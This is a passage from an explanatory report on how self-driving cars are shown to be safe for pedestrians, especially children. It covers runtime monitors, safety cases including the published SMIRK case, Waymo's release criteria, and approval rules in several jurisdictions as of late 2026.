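A runtime monitor checks the system while the car is driving and triggers a safer response when it detects a problem. One kind flags unfamiliar images. It represents each image as a list of numbers taken from inside the detector and measures how far that list is from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the car slows down or stops. Snow, a carnival costume or an adversarial patch might trigger it. Because a patch designed to resemble familiar images might evade the monitor, researchers also need to test monitors against adaptive attacks like this.

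Another kind of monitor checks the car's planned movements against rules, regardless of what caused an error. Zhang and colleagues consider these monitors widely applicable, but better at catching large or lasting errors than subtle ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate causes many stops. DetectorGuard gave a false alert on 0.2% of the KITTI images, which at ten images per second would average one every 50 seconds. If a monitor gave false alerts a thousand times less often, a fleet of 4,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would still have more than 3,000 daily. Malicious attacks appear to be very rare, so nearly every alert would be false or have an innocent cause.

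Stopping isn't always safe, as the San Francisco blackout showed, and Cruise's car dragged a woman during a safety manoeuvre. An attacker could also stop traffic by deliberately triggering a monitor.

A gradual response reduces these risks. Slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph cuts the stopping distance from 14.5 m to 6.6 m without blocking the road. The car can then stop if the warning persists or another sensor detects someone. It should wait less time before stopping outside a school than on a freeway, where a false stop is more dangerous.

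### Which defences help with both accidents and attacks

Slowing down where someone may be hidden is the most broadly useful measure. It works whether a van, darkness or an attacker prevents detection, as long as the car recognises that the place is risky. Independent sensors also help against both accidental failures and attacks, if the car responds to a detection by any one of them. A certified defence against patches helps somewhat with accidental failures too, because its proof holds whatever is in the patch, including a single spot of mud on the lens.

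Other measures can work against each other:

| Measure | Intended benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower detection threshold | Finds more children | Makes false objects easier to create |
| Several frames before braking | Rejects brief errors and attacks | Delays the response to a child who has just appeared |
| Agreement between sensors | Rejects objects that only one sensor reports | Ignores a child whom only one sensor detects |
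| Stopping at any warning | Protects a person ahead | Lets an attacker stop traffic |

Adding children to training data could create a similar conflict. Developers could correct the shortage in lidar data by copying children from some scans and pasting them into others, as they already do with vehicles. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the side effect of pasted vehicles, this might make real children easier to detect but also make false ones easier to create. Pasting children only where they fit the scene, and removing the points their bodies would block, might avoid the problem. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the same detector misses real children and how often it accepts false ones.

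## Safety cases, standards and approval rules

Several of the defences above help in some situations and do harm in others, so someone has to judge whether the car as a whole is safe enough to drive among pedestrians. Companies and regulators increasingly do this with a safety case, a written argument that the car is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step.

### Claims, arguments and doubts

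A safety case starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and gives evidence for each. The argument explains why the evidence is enough. A good case also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. Part of a case about a child hidden 5 m ahead between parked cars might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
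| The car recognises places where a child may be hidden | Speed records from streets near schools | A queue of parents' cars on an unmarked street |
| It slows to 12.5 mph there | Simulations and road tests | A software update changes the planner |
| It detects the child and brakes within 0.5 seconds | Track tests with a child dummy | The dummy is easier to detect than a real child |
| It then stops within 5 m | Braking tests on a dry road | Rain |

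If all four claims are true, the car stops in time, but no single test in the table shows that. The defeaters matter as much as the claims. For example, if rain cuts the deceleration from 7 m/s² to 4 m/s², the car needs 6.7 m to stop and hits the child.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) distinguishes the primary argument, which links the evidence to the claim, from a confidence argument about how far to trust that link. Even if each of the four claims had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 81%.

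### What the standards ask of perception

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and concentrates on malfunctions. Engineers consider what would happen if a lidar stopped sending data, for example, and rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could control it. These ratings determine how strictly they must develop the part. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that controllability is a problematic measure for a car with no driver.

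ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in equipment that works as built. It requires developers to find the "triggering conditions" that expose these weaknesses, such as low sun, and to test how the car responds. They must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find enough of the dangerous situations before launch, because there may be a great many kinds, each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. In 10 million miles of testing, the cars would meet fewer than a tenth of them. Even if engineers taught the cars to handle all of those, the fleet would still meet one of the others about every 11,000 miles.

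UL 4600, a US standard written for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole system, including its support staff and infrastructure. Because some uncertainty will remain at launch, it also requires companies to track safety performance indicators afterwards. These could include the share of children detected too late to brake. However, whoever writes the safety case decides what counts as "safe", so two companies could both follow the standard and aim for very different levels of risk.

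ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the first two standards to machine learning in road vehicles. It gives guidance on setting safety requirements for a trained model, choosing and checking its data, testing it, building an assurance argument and monitoring the model in use. A developer following it would have to show how well the training images represent the pedestrians the car will meet. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate for children.

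AMLAS, a free method from the University of York, is more specific about the steps. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a process and reusable patterns of argument. The process has six stages:

1. Define what the model does and which safety requirements depend on it.
2. Turn those requirements into measurable ones for the model.
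3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. Put it into the complete system and test that.

### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

Companies rarely publish a full safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows ISO 21448 and AMLAS, which calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence.

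SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something that isn't a person. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

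The four-second limit explains the distances in the requirements, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time. These are the main requirements and the results on the verification data:

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
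| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to place pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm.

In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. The complete system met the 3% limit but not the 1% limit, yet the team concluded that it had met every requirement. This may be a drafting error, and outsiders can find it only because the team published everything.

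The requirements tolerate far more misses than false detections. This may be because the team's hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake, and needless braking as almost uncontrollable. The same tolerances would be hard to defend in a car without a driver.

In the complete simulated system, the car began braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It hit one pedestrian at 7 mph after slowing from 25 mph. In the other collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 36 mph. Both runs counted as passes because the team required only that the car start braking.

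### How SMIRK handled a child and a road worker

The data specification required pedestrians of different ages and genders, at distances of 10 to 100 m and from every angle. The simulator had eight human figures, and the only child was a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. He made up an eighth of the dataset, and the team compared this with Sweden, where 12% of pedestrians killed were children or young adults.

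The dataset as a whole was somewhat balanced by age, but the team trained the detector on only three of the figures, all adults, and kept the boy for verification.

With the safety cage, the system missed the boy in only 0.6% of images within 80 m. Beyond 80 m, it missed him in 24% of images but missed the adults in only about 10 of 33,700. Borg and colleagues attribute this to how few pixels a distant child fills. These distant misses fall outside the conditions that SMIRK's safety case covers. Using the values from the first section, a car at 70 km/h needs only about 37 m to stop. Raising the maximum speed to 90 km/h would extend the four-second distance to 100 m and bring these misses within the conditions the case covers.

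The safety cage cut false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23, but raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, 92% of the additional misses involved a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. The cage raised his miss rate from 0.1% to 3.8%.

The cage was trained on three people in casual or business clothes, so it probably rejected the worker because of his clothing. SMIRK's design makes such an error worse, because once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames. The overall figures met the limits in the team's tests but hid a large difference between groups.

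The case also leaves out much of what endangers children in traffic, including parked cars, darkness, rain, groups of pedestrians, and people sitting or lying on the road. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, so the boy returned as strong an echo as an adult. This matters because SMIRK checks the camera only after the radar has detected something. The team excluded deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 excludes them, but planned to study them later.

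SMIRK is therefore weak evidence about real cars, and Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use it in one. It is more useful for showing how much a reader can check when a safety case is published in full.

### Waymo's criteria and outside audits

Waymo describes its own approach in less detail. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company reviews before releasing new software. Several bear directly on pedestrians:

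- **Collision avoidance:** Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its car with a model of an attentive human driver.
- **Predicted collisions:** It estimates collision rates by severity and compares them with rates for human drivers.
- **Traffic rules:** It measures how often the car obeys important rules, in some cases as a success rate per encounter.
- **Vulnerable road users:** It reviews the car's behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
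- **Cybersecurity:** It assesses how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do.

Waymo does not publish the numerical targets in this paper, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the criteria are. The paper also doesn't mention children as a separate group or specify whether the cybersecurity review covers printed patches or false laser light.

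The collision-avoidance tests start when another road user creates a conflict, so they don't assess whether the car should already have been going more slowly, which is the question Koopman raised about the Santa Monica crash. Other criteria could cover the choice of speed, but the published descriptions are too general to show how.

At Waymo, the people in charge of each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with limits on mileage, weather or location, and can roll it out gradually. A separate team writes the safety case, to reduce the risk that people see only the evidence that supports their own work. All of these people, including the final independent reviewer, work for the company.

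Waymo later hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, to audit its safety case and remote-assistance programmes against industry standards and good practice, and announced the audits in November 2025 (Waymo, 2025). This provides some outside scrutiny, but an audit of a programme mainly checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. Two months after the announcement, a remote worker's wrong answer sent a car past a stopped school bus in Austin. One mistake doesn't prove that the audit was poor, but it shows why an audit can't replace records of how often remote workers answer correctly.

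### When the average improves and one group suffers

Companies often judge safety by comparison with human drivers and count fewer injuries overall as success. Koopman and Widen object that a better total can hide a shift in risk from one group of road users to another. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed.

With the rounded US figures from the section on fleet records, total deaths would fall from 36,000 to 18,000 a year, while pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,300 to 14,600. Pedestrians' share of deaths would rise from a fifth to four fifths. Almost all the lives saved would be those of people in vehicles.

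*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists questions to ask about any risk, including whether the people exposed to it benefit from it and had a say in the decision. A child walking to school may never ride in a robotaxi and has no say in whether robotaxis use the street.

Koopman and Widen would require a self-driving car to meet several safety limits, not just a low overall risk. One limit could forbid a higher risk for pedestrians or for people in poor districts. They note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district also has an unusually large number of emergency calls, so this doesn't show that the cars drove worse there.

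Favarò and colleagues say that choosing between average results and behaviour in single events is a "false choice", and that Waymo uses both. In the past, one serious event has been enough to block a release. Waymo's record shows no sign that risk has shifted to pedestrians as a group, since the reduction in injury crashes was larger for pedestrians (93%) than overall (82%). But SMIRK's road worker shows how a good result for pedestrians can hide a poor one for some of them, and Waymo doesn't publish its results by age.

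A stronger objection is that extra limits could delay cars that would save lives. Koopman and Widen accept that some limits might reduce the overall benefit. But if the cars are as much safer than human drivers as Waymo's figures suggest, a rule that no group should be worse off than with human drivers would reduce that benefit only slightly. It would be hard to prove that small groups are no worse off. Deaths of child pedestrians are too rare for a fleet comparison, so a regulator would have to rely on injuries, track tests and detection records broken down by age.

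### Approval rules in December 2026

**United Nations.** On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless cars. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes two regulations. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, as the EU, the UK and Japan do. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can build into their own law.

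GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global regulation, which would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. The summary mentions no requirement for a test with a child dummy or for evidence on deceived sensors. A manufacturer could include both in its safety case, and an assessor could ask for them.

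**European Union.** Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must document why the system is free of unreasonable risk, undergo an audit and pass tests. The rules cover pedestrians but don't appear to set a separate standard for children. They rely on the UN cybersecurity regulation to address attacks. They also suggest an acceptable rate of one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 20 mph, that is one per 200 million miles, less than half the US rate for all road deaths. But Koopman and Widen criticise overall averages of this kind.

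**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's. It leaves most details to later rules, including what evidence companies must provide on children and attacks. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

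US federal law doesn't require approval or a safety case before a company puts a driverless car on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which mostly concern conventional equipment. The only federal test covered here that uses a child dummy is in the emergency-braking standard, which isn't yet compulsory. NHTSA can order a recall when it finds a defect, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not traditionally weighed a defect against the car's overall safety record. Waymo therefore can't use its good injury figures to excuse its school-bus violations. The US has endorsed the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), but that doesn't make it US law.

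States can add their own rules. California issues permits for particular roads and conditions, and companies must certify that their cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks. In 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed also requiring a safety case. Texas relies mainly on companies' own statements that their cars meet its requirements.

China helped draft the global regulation and is preparing compulsory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will build on the UN text and add more detailed technical requirements. They are not final, so it is unclear whether they will include tests with child dummies. China already has a compulsory cybersecurity standard for vehicles.

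| Rules | Safety case | Tests with children | Evidence on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Required | None specified in the summary | None on sensors in the summary |
| EU | Similar documents and an audit | No separate standard apparent | Cybersecurity approval |
| UK | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules |
| US federal | Not required | Emergency braking only, not yet compulsory | Voluntary guidance |
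| California | Proposed in 2025 | None specific to driverless cars | Company certifies cybersecurity |
| China | Standards in preparation | Not yet clear | Cybersecurity standard |

### What an argument adds, and how it fails

Tests can cover only a small sample of the situations a car will meet, but a safety argument can give a reason to expect good behaviour in the rest. For example, a car that always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors can confirm is clear doesn't need a separate test for every object that might appear from behind a van. An argument can also combine evidence that means little in isolation, such as a miss rate, a tracking delay and a braking distance, and reveal what evidence is missing. Anyone writing a safety case that covers children would soon notice the lack of results by age.

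A safety case's argument fails if one of its assumptions is false. Uber's cars in Tempe depended on an operator who would watch the road, but the operator was looking down. A system can also meet the written requirement without achieving its purpose, as when SMIRK's car braked but still hit a pedestrian at almost full speed.

People who want a product approved may also accept weak evidence. Independent reviewers reduce this risk, but they usually see only what the company chooses to show them, and the company often pays them. Publishing the safety case would let others look for mistakes, but companies have commercial reasons to keep it private, and some details could help an attacker.

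A software update can make a sound safety case out of date by changing a behaviour that the old evidence described. Waymo's published process already included criteria and gradual releases when cars running a new version of its software began driving past stopped school buses. Before the cars receive an update, the company therefore has to work out which claims it affects and test those again.
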